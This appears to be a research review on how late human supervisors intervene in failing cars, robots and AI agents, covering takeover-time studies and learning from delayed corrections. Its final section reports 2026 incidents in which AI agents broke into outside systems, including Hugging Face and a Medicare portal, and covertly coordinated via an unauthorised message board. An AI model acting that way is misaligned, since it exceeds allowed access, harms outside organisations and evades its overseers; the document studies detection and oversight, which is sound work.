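A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and others combined 129 studies. According to Liang and colleagues, it covered 520 takeover cases, whose mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Each case is an average over a group of drivers, so individual drivers' times must range at least as widely.

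Drivers can take a long time to take over when there is no urgent danger. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton (2017) in which such takeovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, with a long tail of slow responses. Eriksson and Stanton argued that researchers should report the full distribution and not just an average. With a tail like this, a back-dating constant set at the average is too long for most takeovers and far too short for the slowest ones.

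The urgency of a takeover depends on the time budget, which is the time between the request and the danger. The meta-analysis found that drivers with a longer budget responded later but generally handled the takeover better. A measured takeover time therefore partly reflects how much time the experimenter allowed.

Traffic and secondary tasks matter too. In an experiment by Körber and others (2016), which Liang and colleagues include in their review, drivers responded to an audible request in an urgent situation. Some of them were holding a phone conversation. These are the mean takeover times in seconds:

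| Traffic | Younger, no task | Younger, on the phone | Older, no task | Older, on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.58 | 2.76 | 2.41 | 2.62 |
| Medium | 3.32 | 3.70 | 3.41 | 3.25 |
| High | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.41 | 3.56 |

Going from low to high traffic added almost a second on average, while the phone call added about 0.15 seconds. Age made hardly any difference here, but in another experiment older drivers who had been reading took 0.7 seconds longer than younger ones. Within each group in the table, the standard deviation was about a second or more, so drivers in the same conditions differed by as much as the traffic changed the average.

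Some of this variation comes from things that an ordinary vehicle log doesn't record. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) analysed 466 simulator takeovers by 57 drivers, who had seven seconds each time to avoid a collision. Drivers who better understood the surrounding situation responded faster. The researchers needed questionnaires and eye-tracking glasses to find this out.

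### California's test drivers

California's early disengagement reports contain much shorter times. The reports for 2015 to 2017 included the test driver's reaction time, which the DMV defined as the time from when the driver "was alerted of the technology failure" until they took manual control. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) reports that earlier studies of these data put the average at 0.83 to 0.87 seconds. One of those studies compared its average with the average braking reaction times of car drivers (1.13 seconds) and motorcyclists (0.60 seconds).

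These were trained test drivers whose job was to watch the car. Their times were measured from the alert, so the figure excludes any time the car had been failing before it. It's also unclear what the companies measured when there was no alert. Drivers initiated about half of the disengagements that Waymo reported between 2014 and 2016, and in some of those the car may not have signalled anything.

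Takeover times were similar in a larger set of manufacturers' data. Favarò and others (2019) collected data on 1,143 takeovers from four companies, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. In their review, Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from these data, compared with 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis, and conclude that real cars and simulators can give substantially different results.

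The simulator alone can't account for the gap of about 1.6 seconds. A simulator can't reproduce the danger of a real road, but the two groups of drivers were also doing different things. The test drivers' job was to watch the road, while many people in simulator studies were reading, talking on the phone or watching a video.

Reaction times may also change as the automation improves. Song and colleagues note that earlier researchers expected test drivers to respond more slowly as they came to trust the cars. If they did, a company that kept using an old measurement of its drivers' reaction times would back-date later failures by too little.

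### A silent failure with a known onset

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, measured latency from the onset of the failure. Twenty people supervised a simulated car as it drove round a bend at 8 metres per second, about 18 miles per hour. At a planned moment in each 15-second trial, the car began without warning to steer slightly too much or too little. The supervisor took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel.

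The researchers used 28 versions of the failure. If nobody had acted, the car would have left the road 2.2 seconds after the onset in the most abrupt version and 19.5 seconds after it in the gentlest. They repeated four versions six times each and mixed in the other 24 so that people couldn't learn to expect one particular drift.

Mole and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results:

time left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × F

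F is the number of seconds from the onset until the car would leave the road without a takeover. The response time is F minus the time left:

response time = 0.64 × F − 0.33

For the four repeated failures, their model gives these averages in seconds, along with the standard deviation of a typical person's responses:

| Time until the car leaves the road (F) | Response time | Time left at takeover | Spread for one person |
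|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 4.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 7.1 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| 9.6 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 0.7 |

Each additional second before the car would leave the road led people to respond 0.64 seconds later and left them 0.36 seconds more to spare. The second column would be the same in every row if people had a fixed reaction time, and the third would be if they always waited until a fixed safety margin remained.

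Measuring each supervisor separately and using a constant for each could remove only about a third of the variation in response time among failures of equal severity. About 35% of that variation came from differences between people, and about 61% came from the same person responding differently from one trial to the next. The difference in response time between severe and gentle failures would also remain.

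In half of the trials, the supervisors also had to listen for certain letters in a stream of speech. For the four repeated failures, this delayed the takeover by an average of 0.19 seconds. The 2019 meta-analysis had found little effect from tasks that involve only listening. The delay is also small compared with the 4.7-second difference between the first and last rows of the table.

The conditions favoured quick responses. There was no traffic, and each person did 192 trials that all contained a failure, so the failures can't have been very surprising. The supervisors kept the car on the road in all but nine trials. The meta-analysis estimated that drivers who don't expect a takeover request respond about a second later than those who have already experienced one. Mole and colleagues calculated that with an extra second of delay, more than 75% of failures in which the car stopped turning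 would take it out of its lane, on both a typical British motorway bend and a typical rural bend.

### Why a slowly growing danger gets a late response

One explanation is that supervisors add up the signs of an error over time and act when the total is large enough. Suppose that the visible error grows by k units per second from the onset. After T seconds the error is kT, and the accumulated total is kT² / 2. A supervisor who acts when the total reaches A responds after

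T = √(2A / k)

With A set to 2 and k to 1, the supervisor responds after 2 seconds, when the error has reached 2 units. If the error grows a quarter as fast, the supervisor responds after 4 seconds, when the error is only 1 unit. As in Mole and colleagues' experiment, the supervisor responds later to the slower failure but still has a larger safety margin.

The model also gives roughly the right slope. In the experiment, the car's turning rate was wrong by a constant amount, so the error in its direction grew steadily and its distance from the correct path grew with the square of time. The time until the car left the road therefore also varied with 1 / √k. A supervisor who adds up errors in direction would respond after a fixed proportion of F, which is close to the line found in the experiment. Other mechanisms could produce the same line, so this doesn't prove that people add up errors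 in direction.

Zhu, Meger and Dudek's formula for robot supervisors has a similar structure. The driving results suggest that a supervisor's latency will vary from failure to failure even if their threshold never changes.

Braking follows the same pattern. As a car approaches the vehicle ahead, that vehicle fills more of the driver's view, which is called looming. Wang and Zhou measure it as the closing speed divided by the gap. They cite studies of real rear-end conflicts in which a looming threshold or the build-up of evidence described the start of braking better than a fixed reaction time did.

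Supervision seems to add some delay. *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (2019) examined silent failures of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. According to Mole and colleagues' summary, drivers braked later than when driving manually, and later still when the failure was less critical. Two models reproduced this pattern. In one, drivers ignore the looming (the growth of the lead car's image as it gets closer) that they expect the system to handle. In the other, drivers are less alert and evidence of the need to brake builds up more slowly.

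*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found a similar delay in a simulator. Drivers supervising the automation began their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than those driving manually, and had less time left before a collision. Reaction times from ordinary driving would therefore be a poor back-dating constant, even for an emergency.

### When the supervisor sees the danger and doesn't act in time

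Some supervisors never respond, so they have no response time to measure. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), 106 drivers had to supervise highly reliable automation in three test-track experiments. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and they had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. The study concludes that looking at a threat is not enough if the driver doesn't understand that it calls for action. Mole and colleagues' supervisors, who had a different task and also expected a failure every few seconds, left the road in only 0.25% of trials.

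When an engineer calculates average latency from logged takeovers, the result describes only the people who responded, because it leaves out drivers who crashed without intervening. Mole and colleagues had a milder version of this problem, because about 14% of their trials ended before the supervisor took over. They treated those responses as longer than the trial rather than leaving them out.

### Takeovers on real roads

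Wang and Zhou assembled ADAS-TO, a collection of 16,446 takeovers from Level 2 systems by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and the ten seconds after the system switched off, with road video and records of speed, steering and pedal use.

Reviewers classified about 60% of the clips as turns, lane changes or stops at traffic lights and signs. Many of these drivers presumably just wanted to turn or change lanes. If an engineer back-dated every takeover in the collection by the same number of seconds, most of the actions marked as failing would come from these manoeuvres. Sorting the clips also took judgement, and when the researchers relabelled 325 of them without seeing the first labels, the two sets agreed 79% of the time.

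The main analysis uses 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in the lane or kept following another vehicle. Most involved braking or steering, and in 65.6% of those the driver began to act while the system was still on. The log entry therefore often comes after the driver starts to intervene, partly because many systems switch off in response to the brake pedal. But the median lead was only 0.08 seconds, less time than the drifting robot takes for one action, so the logged time is typically a good record of when the driver intervened. The clips don't show when the failure began, if there was one.

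The danger often peaked after the takeover. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. For takeovers with braking, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

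This happens because the time to collision starts to rise only when the car is slowing, relative to the vehicle ahead, by more than

(closing speed)² / gap

With a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, that is 1.25 metres per second squared. If the driver has not begun to slow the car a second later, the gap is 15 metres and the required figure has risen to about 1.7. Even after the driver responds, the margin keeps shrinking until the braking is strong enough.

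Someone who placed the failure at the moment of greatest danger would often put it after control had switched to the driver. The data can't show whether the driver made things better or worse, because nobody knows what the system would have done if it had stayed on.

Wang and Zhou also tried to measure how far the system departed from human driving before the takeover. They fitted a formula for human braking to 822 takeovers. Starting from the car's position and speed at a given moment, they used the formula to simulate one second of driving and compared the simulated looming with the actual looming. If the real car was closing in faster than the simulated one, they called the difference excess looming.

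The study covered 1,887 approaches to a vehicle ahead, 308 of which ended with the system switching off within three seconds. Each 0.01 per second of excess looming was associated with about 20% higher odds of a switch-off in the next quarter-second. An investigator could use the same comparison to look for when a system stopped braking as a person would, which is the kind of measurement the third rule needs. For now the signal is weak. Adding it to a model that already used speed and looming raised the model's score for distinguishing the two outcomes from 0.756 to 0.765, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

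### Experienced robot operators wait longer

Supervisors can often let a stuck robot wait, so their patience may affect latency more than their reaction time does. In the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, the 11 novices intervened earlier than the 11 people with intermediate experience and the five experienced operators.

According to the study's analysis of variance, experience accounted for only about 7% of the variation in timing, and the choice of tunnel for about 30%. Most of the rest came from differences among people with similar experience in the same tunnel. If the analysis used seconds, as the paper's chart does, the standard deviation of this remaining variation was about 107 seconds. Some of the difference between tunnels may come from how the researchers staged the failures. In the third tunnel, the planned failure came near the end of the mission, and few participants recognised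 it.

The novices intervened earlier, but the robot did not explore a significantly larger area after they stepped in than when it was left alone. The other two groups did improve on the robot's own performance. The novices were still about as confident as the experienced operators, at 7.0 compared with 6.8 on a ten-point scale.

The study included only five experienced operators, so the result needs repeating. Each person could intervene only once per tunnel, which may have made some hold back. Still, the study shows that experience doesn't always shorten latency. California's test drivers took over within about a second of an alert, while these operators deliberately gave the robot time.

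### Choosing a back-dating constant

These measurements allow a rough test of how well a constant can work. Suppose that a log contains equal numbers of Mole and colleagues' four repeated failures, and that every supervisor takes exactly the average time for that failure: 1.1, 2.7, 4.2 or 5.8 seconds. The average error in the recorded failure time then depends on the constant:

| Failure moved back by | Where the number comes from | Average error |
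|---|---|---|
| 0 s | No back-dating | 3.4 s |
| 0.85 s | California's test drivers | 2.6 s |
| 2 s | The window in Sirius | 1.9 s |
| 2.72 s | Average of the 2019 meta-analysis | 1.6 s |

Back-dating every takeover in this log by the same amount leaves an average error of at least 1.6 seconds. Using 2.72 seconds reaches that minimum only by coincidence, since that figure is the time taken to respond to a request. Real supervisors also vary around these averages, so the true error would be larger. The best constant still removes more than half of the error, which may be enough for training a controller on thousands of takeovers. For a single takeover, it can be wrong by three seconds even when the supervisor behaves exactly as expected.

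A log that records the vehicle's movements offers a better clue, the time left at the takeover. Turning Mole and colleagues' line around gives

latency ≈ 1.78 × time left − 0.92

A driver who took over with one second left would have responded after about 0.9 seconds, and one with three seconds left after about 4.4 seconds. Having more time left suggests that the failure developed slowly, so its start should be dated further back from the takeover.

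The formula works only if the driver was paying attention. A distracted driver might let the vehicle drift slowly for eight seconds and take over with one second left, and the formula would then place the onset about seven seconds too late. The investigator would need to know either how fast the drift was growing or whether the driver was watching. The vehicle's recorded path may show how fast the drift was growing, but it won't show whether the driver was watching.

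Even the brief delay between a driver's decision and the resulting movement may not be constant. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, built a model that uses the driver's actions after a takeover to continually re-estimate this delay, how accurately the driver judges distances, and how strongly they react to approaching objects. In a test with 41 people, it predicted more of the hazardous takeovers, and did so earlier, than versions that didn't adapt. Because the model adjusts these estimates together, the result doesn't show how much the changing delay contributed.

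A constant is safer as a limit on how far back to search, because an investigator can choose a period longer than almost any plausible latency and look through it for the first sign of trouble. The 30 seconds of data that California's DMV may now request would cover even the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's unhurried responses, which took 25.7 seconds, and about four seconds before the takeover request, when something may already have gone wrong. Labelling all 30 seconds as failing would be a mistake, because in most takeovers the car would have been driving normally for much of that time.

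## Whether allowing for the delay trains a better controller

Zhu and colleagues tested whether training on late corrections produces a worse controller, and whether a method that allows for the delay can make up the loss.

Their model is the running score described earlier, in which a supervisor intervenes when the errors over the last w steps add up to more than a threshold, α. A higher α means a later intervention.

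### What late corrections cost

The direct test of delay used a simulated humanoid body. The body is too hard for people to control, so the expert was a program that already controlled it well. The penalty for each action was the squared difference between the controller's action and the expert's.

Zhu and colleagues then trained HG-DAgger, which copies only what the expert does after taking over, on three sets of expert data of equal size:

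| Average delay in the data | Reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4165 | 194 |
| Average | 3714 | 310 |
| High | 3343 | 323 |

The controller trained on the latest corrections earned about 20% less reward than the one trained on the earliest. The gap is more than twice the largest standard deviation, though the middle result is less clearly separated from the other two. The amount of data was the same, so the difference must come from what the corrections showed. An expert who steps in late demonstrates how to recover from a bad situation but not how to avoid it.

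### Learning from Delayed Intervention

Zhu and colleagues' method, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), uses many takeovers to learn a cost for every action, without choosing a step at which each failure began. It then trains the controller to avoid high-cost actions.

The expert first grades how far each error had gone, either straight after the intervention or once all the data are in:

1. The controller made a minor mistake, such as a small deviation.
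2. It made a serious mistake. It would have crashed within 10 steps, slowed down a lot or missed a clear chance to finish the task.
3. The run was about to end unless the expert acted at once.
4. The crash had already happened, or the expert could no longer prevent it.

These grades stand in for α. LfDI then compares pairs of segments, each w steps long. Suppose that segment i ended in an intervention with grade αᵢ, and segment j ended without one under a threshold of αⱼ. If αᵢ is at least as high as αⱼ, then

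cost of i > αᵢ ≥ αⱼ ≥ cost of j

and segment i must have been worse. If αᵢ is lower, LfDI draws no conclusion, because a strict supervisor may have stopped a small error that a patient one would have let pass.

In the example of the drifting robot, the segment that ends at step 54 already contains 15 drifting actions, but the supervisor hasn't intervened yet. A fixed five-step window would exclude all 15, so Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) would count them as good. LfDI only ranks the segment ending at step 60 as worse overall. Sound actions also appear in many segments that end without an intervention, while drifting actions appear mostly in segments that end with one, so over many comparisons the drifting actions should end up with higher costs.

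To learn from a pair, LfDI adds up its current cost estimates for each segment, giving totals Cᵢ and Cⱼ, and calculates the probability that i was worse:

P = e^Cᵢ / (e^Cᵢ + e^Cⱼ)

Training raises this probability, P, wherever the order is known. When the totals are equal, P is 0.5 and training pushes them apart, but when they are 3 and 1, P is already 0.88 and the estimates change little.

The comparisons put segments in order but don't fix the size of the costs. LfDI therefore also takes expert actions, a*, adds a random disturbance ε to each, and trains the cost to match the size of the disturbance by minimising

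(c(s, a* + ε) − ‖ε‖)²

If the expert steered left by 0.3 and the disturbed action steers left by 0.1, the cost should be 0.2.

The last stage trains a new controller, π, to minimise

c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a*‖²

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The second term applies only where the expert acted, but the first applies in every recorded situation. Steps 40 to 59 of the robot example, which HG-DAgger ignores, now count in training. The controller has to find a cheaper action there, although nobody demonstrated one.

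### The driving tests

Human experts then supervised a car in a two-dimensional traffic simulator. The researchers set a target for how much error the experts should tolerate and raised it as the car improved, so some of the experts' delay was deliberate.

The car had to drive as far as possible on a four-lane highway, get through a roundabout, or turn left across traffic at an intersection. A run ended early if the car collided, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

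| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: ended early | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: ended early | Intersection: completed | Intersection: ended early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 72% | 24% | 51% | 40% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61% | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| EIL, as adapted | 130 | 100% | 61% | 30% | 48% | 44% |
| Disturbance loss only | 381 | 84% | 56% | 40% | 50% | 45% |

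On the highway, LfDI's car went 1.8 times as far as HG-DAgger's, at a slightly lower speed. Either part of LfDI's cost function alone did worse than HG-DAgger. The disturbance loss, which ignores when the expert intervened, and the segment comparisons each gave a distance of 381. Knowing when people intervened therefore helped only when something else fixed the scale of the costs.

When Zhu and colleagues replaced the grades with the much less accurate targets they had given the experts, the distance fell to 706. That removed about half of LfDI's lead over HG-DAgger, but LfDI still beat every other method. LfDI also learned from extra runs without a supervisor, in which every crash received a grade of 4. Without those runs, the distance was 833.

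At the intersection, allowing for the delay made LfDI somewhat safer than HG-DAgger, with fewer runs ending early, but LfDI completed no more turns. Zhu and colleagues point out that other cars in the simulator sometimes crash into each other and block the road, so even an expert can't always get through. In those runs, the best a controller can do is avoid crashing too.

The highway data contained over 2,200 interventions, the most of any task, which may have favoured a method that learns from interventions. With only 150 late interventions on the humanoid, LfDI earned a reward of 3863, compared with 3344 for HG-DAgger, recovering about 63% of the reward HG-DAgger lost to delay. But training with the disturbance loss alone earned 3587, so nearly half of that improvement is available without using the timing.

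### What EIL's result says about fixed windows

EIL's car drove fastest on the highway and crashed on every run. Zhu and colleagues attribute the crashes to EIL's assumption that an action is good if the supervisor doesn't intervene. When the supervisor is late, some of those actions are already part of the failure, and EIL learns to repeat them.

They tried windows of 5 and 30 steps. Treating everything outside the window as good and treating all 30 steps as bad both worked poorly, which suggests that the 30 steps included both good and bad actions. They settled on counting only the actions outside the 30-step window as good.

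This is evidence against one use of a fixed window. Spencer and colleagues, who invented the method, didn't choose the version tested here and might have tuned it better. In the roundabout, EIL matched HG-DAgger on completed runs and had fewer early endings, so a window isn't always worse than none. The comparison also leaves out Sirius, which drops the actions inside the window from training instead of labelling them bad, and could do better on the same data.

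### From simulated delay to real supervisors

The humanoid result is the clearest evidence that delay does harm, but the supervisor there was a formula that delayed because it tolerated some error, not because it took time to react. In an emergency the formula intervenes at once, while a person who needs a second to react would be late. The test therefore leaves out human reaction time in sudden failures and could understate the harm. The formula is more realistic for slow failures, since Mole and colleagues found that drivers also respond later when an error grows slowly.

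The choice of simulated supervisor can change which method looks best. *Q-OIL* ranked six learning methods with four real people supervising two simulated robot tasks, then repeated the ranking with three simulated supervisors. A supervisor that judged each action separately favoured HG-DAgger, while one that stepped in when progress had stalled over several steps reproduced the human ranking exactly. Zhu and colleagues' formula also uses several past steps, which is a point in its favour, but they didn't compare its timing with that of real people. Predicting individual takeovers is much harder than ranking methods, and only 17.5% of the interventions predicted by the stalled-progress supervisor matched real ones.

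RLIF, which penalises the last action before a takeover, failed to learn within the training budget when real people supervised it. Delay may be part of the reason, since RLIF's own simulated tests used a supervisor with no latency. However, another reinforcement learner without that penalty also failed, and the budget was only 8,000 steps for one task and 12,000 for the other.

*Q-OIL* proposes a method that handles the steps before a takeover without estimating when the failure began. The method gives the learner a bonus for each human correction. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a bonus at step 60 would also raise the value of steps 40 to 59, and the robot would learn to drift in order to be corrected. Q-OIL instead judges what follows each action using a second value estimate that excludes the bonus, so the bonus raises the value of only the corrected steps. When the researchers removed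 this separation, success fell as the bonus grew. A designer can therefore prevent one kind of harm from late corrections without knowing how late they were.

### Late corrections also teach recovery

There is a reasonable case for keeping late corrections. Any controller will sometimes get into trouble, and only a supervisor who has let the trouble develop can demonstrate how to recover from it. On this view, a controller trained only on prompt corrections will be unable to recover from its first serious mistake.

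In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a real robot arm with four tasks, including folding a towel. For the late corrections, an operator watched the robot and stepped in when an error happened or seemed likely. For the early ones, a headset showed the operator the robot's next 30 planned actions, or 1.5 seconds of movement, so they could step in before an error.

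They trained controllers in two ways. One was HG-DAgger. The other paired the movement the robot had planned with the one it actually made under human correction, and trained the controller to prefer the second. Each controller learned from five runs with corrections. These are the success rates, averaged over the four tasks:

| Training method | Late corrections | Early corrections | Three late runs and two early |
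|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Preference training | 31% | 54% | 12% |

The first row supports the case for late corrections. Early corrections alone gave HG-DAgger no consistent advantage, and the mixture did best on all four tasks. With preference training, early corrections did best on every task and the mixture did worst. Jiang and colleagues don't establish why mixing hurt performance so much with preference training. The finding needs repeating, because each result rests on 25 trials per task and only five runs of corrections.

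Under both methods, late corrections made the controllers more likely to make recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong, such as backing away from an object they were about to grasp correctly. Early corrections reduced these movements to roughly a tenth.

The humanoid result is consistent with HG-DAgger's row here. The humanoid test compared data sets with different average delays, and none of them deliberately combined early and late corrections. A designer may want both if the controller can detect when recovery is needed.

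LfDI still copies everything the expert does after a late takeover, but it also penalizes the actions that led to it. The controller can therefore learn both how to recover and to avoid situations that require it, so the value of recovery examples is also no argument against allowing for the delay.

Timing won't help with every kind of learning, though. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) inferred what a person wanted a robot to do from their corrections, and found that the timing of those corrections added little when refining the task's objectives. Late corrections left little of the movement to infer anything from.

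### Whether automatic triggers remove the problem

If people intervene late, a program could decide for them when to intervene. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) describes one built for a two-armed robot. It compares the camera images and the robot's planned actions with a memory of successful runs. When the plan no longer resembles what worked before, the program hands control to a human operator. It keeps checking the robot's plans and takes control back once they look sound again.

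After two rounds of corrections and retraining on seven tasks, the average results were:

| Who switched control | Success | Operator's time in control, per task |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | 68.6% | 180 s |
| AutoIntervene | 80.0% | 123 s |

Tang and Zhi attribute this improvement to the return of control rather than to earlier detection. An operator who hands back control late keeps recording after the problem is over. If a recovery takes 4 seconds and the operator holds on for another 2, a third of the recorded correction shows what the robot could already do. This explanation fits the shorter operator time, but the experiment automated both the takeover and the return. Separating their effects would require one group with automatic takeovers and manual returns, and another with manual takeovers and automatic returns.

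AutoIntervene's detection test also leaves open whether allowing for the delay trains a better controller. The researchers moved a box by 5 centimetres so that the robot would miss its lid, and the program handed over control correctly in all ten runs. It didn't interrupt any of the ten normal runs. But a handover counted as correct up to 3 seconds, or 90 robot actions, after the failed grasp, and the test didn't compare the program's timing with a human's. In another test, the robot's target was lower than expected but looked much the same. The program again handed over every time, but it could let the robot repeat the failed grasp first.

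Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) also automated the correction itself in *UniIntervene*. Their program estimates how close the robot is to finishing and tracks how that estimate changes over the last eight steps. If progress stalls, a second controller steers the robot towards a situation that led to higher estimates in earlier runs. A person can still take over when this fails.

This program waits on purpose, because the estimate often dips briefly during normal work. In two runs that Deng and colleagues describe, the program intervened when the estimate reached its lowest point rather than when it first fell. They warn that a poor estimate could make the program act "too early or too late". An engineer who recorded the failure at the time of such an intervention would still have to back-date it.

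Across five tasks, robots trained with UniIntervene succeeded in 88% of trials, compared with 81% when people made all the corrections. Human control fell from 34.3% of training steps to 14.6%. At least some of the gain came from better recovery. On two of the tasks, removing the program's memory of good situations to return to lowered success from 95% to 85%, even though it still decided when to intervene just as accurately.

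The higher success rate did not recur in a later test by the same research group. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used a partly different set of five tasks, on which UniIntervene and human correction both averaged 83.67% success. UniIntervene still needed less human control, at 18.8% of steps compared with 54.0%, so the saving in human work is the more dependable benefit.

The newer system also learns when to hand control back as the robot improves. On a ring-moving task, the share of time under the robot's own controller rose from 36% to 91% during training. UniIntervene++ averaged 89.67% success with people in control for under 1% of steps, although some form of automatic help was active for more than half of the steps. When Lin and colleagues replaced its learned choices with random ones at fixed odds, success fell from 88% to 75% on the ring task and from 85% to 80%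 on towel folding. Those choices cover when to step in, what help to give and when to hand back control, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the handback's timing.

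## How late people find failures in the logs of AI agents

People who supervise cars and robots usually correct a failure within seconds or minutes. An AI agent's failure can go uncorrected for months, because the agent may work with nobody watching. A supervisor can approve the agent's actions one at a time, watch the run and interrupt it, or read the log after the run ends.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file. The user can refuse a bad action before it happens, so the latency can be close to zero if the action looks wrong on its own, but often it doesn't. In the example where a wrong decision at step 7 becomes visible only at step 50, the user may approve that decision and the next 42 actions.

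People also stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". The log then shows a human approval next to the failing action, which looks like evidence of oversight even if the user approved the action without reading it.

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, Anthropic researchers analysed millions of interactions with agents. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops.

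These trends are compatible because a user who has switched approval off has to interrupt the agent to stop a bad action, which a user who approves every action can refuse. The higher interruption rate therefore doesn't show that the agent got worse or that experienced users were more careful. Those users may also have given it harder tasks.

The interruption rate doesn't give the latency, because it doesn't show when the mistake behind each interruption happened. The length of a turn does limit how long a user has to step in. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away for a minute will often find the turn finished. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months.

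After a run has ended, a supervisor can no longer correct it but can still repair the damage, stop similar runs and change what the next controller learns. The latency then depends on when someone reads the log and recognises the failure.

### Four dates for each failure

Finding a problem, tracing it to an agent and telling other people about it are separate events. In several cases from 2026, they happened days or months apart:

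| Case | Act | Detection | Attribution to an agent | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | August | August | September 9 |
| Three Claude models enter the systems of three organisations | From April | July 24 | July 24 | July 27 to the organisations, July 30 to the public |
| OpenAI agents use an unauthorised message board during training | From May 12 | Late May, by one internal team | Late May | August 5 |
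| An OpenAI agent enters nonpublic parts of Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | August | August | September 10, to the government |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | By July 13 at Hugging Face, July 19 at OpenAI | July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |

The Anthropic breaches happened during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs. The company began the review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and found all three cases the next day. Most of the delay since April therefore came before the review began. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the breaches themselves.

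People couldn't have read all 141,006 logs in time. The Who&When experts needed roughly half an hour per log, and at that rate the work would take one person about 35 working years.

Anthropic used AI agents for the search instead, and they missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company came across that set in August, while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The set contained the January breach, which Anthropic disclosed on September 9, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

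Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but the search would have missed any breach that left none of the signs used in the first scan.

In the Australian case, the government learned of the agent's actions 84 days after they happened. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent was researching public spending on medicines when it entered nonpublic areas of the portal and wrote files to an internal server. Officials knew of no access to personal Medicare information.

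Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, detected a break-in by AI agents, but a different company identified whose agents they were. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16, without knowing who was running them. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI to its misbehaving agents, but nothing yet connected them to Hugging Face.

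Each company had records of only part of the incident. The connection came on July 20, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it learned that the credentials had already been cancelled.

### When the Hugging Face failure began

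OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC on July 19, about five and a half hours after the alert. How late this was depends on which earlier event counts as the onset. These dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*:

| Possible onset | Date | Days until OpenAI began stopping the runs |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves a note for other agents | May 12 | 68 |
| Agents gain unauthorised internet access through an internal service | May 26 | 54 |
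| Agents gain administrator access to that service | June 26 | 23 |
| Agents set up a new message board | July 8 | 11 |
| Agents obtain internal data from Hugging Face | July 11 | 8 |

An investigator interested only in the break-in would choose July 11, but explaining why agents that should have worked separately were cooperating would require going back to May.

The decisive-step rule is hard to apply here. OpenAI rebuilt the internal service in early July, which happened to erase the first message board, but agents had a new one within days and the break-in still happened. Blocking the first board in May might have prevented the break-in, because the main model behind the attack was trained while agents had access to the board and the internet. Testing this would mean retraining the model without that access, which is far more work than restarting a failed run.

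People at OpenAI had also seen signs of trouble well before July 19. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board. On June 27, responders to a security alert linked suspicious activity to agents in a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. When a larger problem led to a security incident on July 5, the leaders of the response still didn't understand the board's significance, and the tests resumed on July 7.

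Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In an organisation, latency also includes the time information takes to reach someone who understands it and has the authority to stop the run.

Investigators can also misread why agents stopped. Many of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time early on July 12. An outside process probably shut them down, before Hugging Face locked out the rest and a week before OpenAI intervened. An investigator who assumed that a supervisor had stopped them would miss that no supervisor at OpenAI had noticed the attack.

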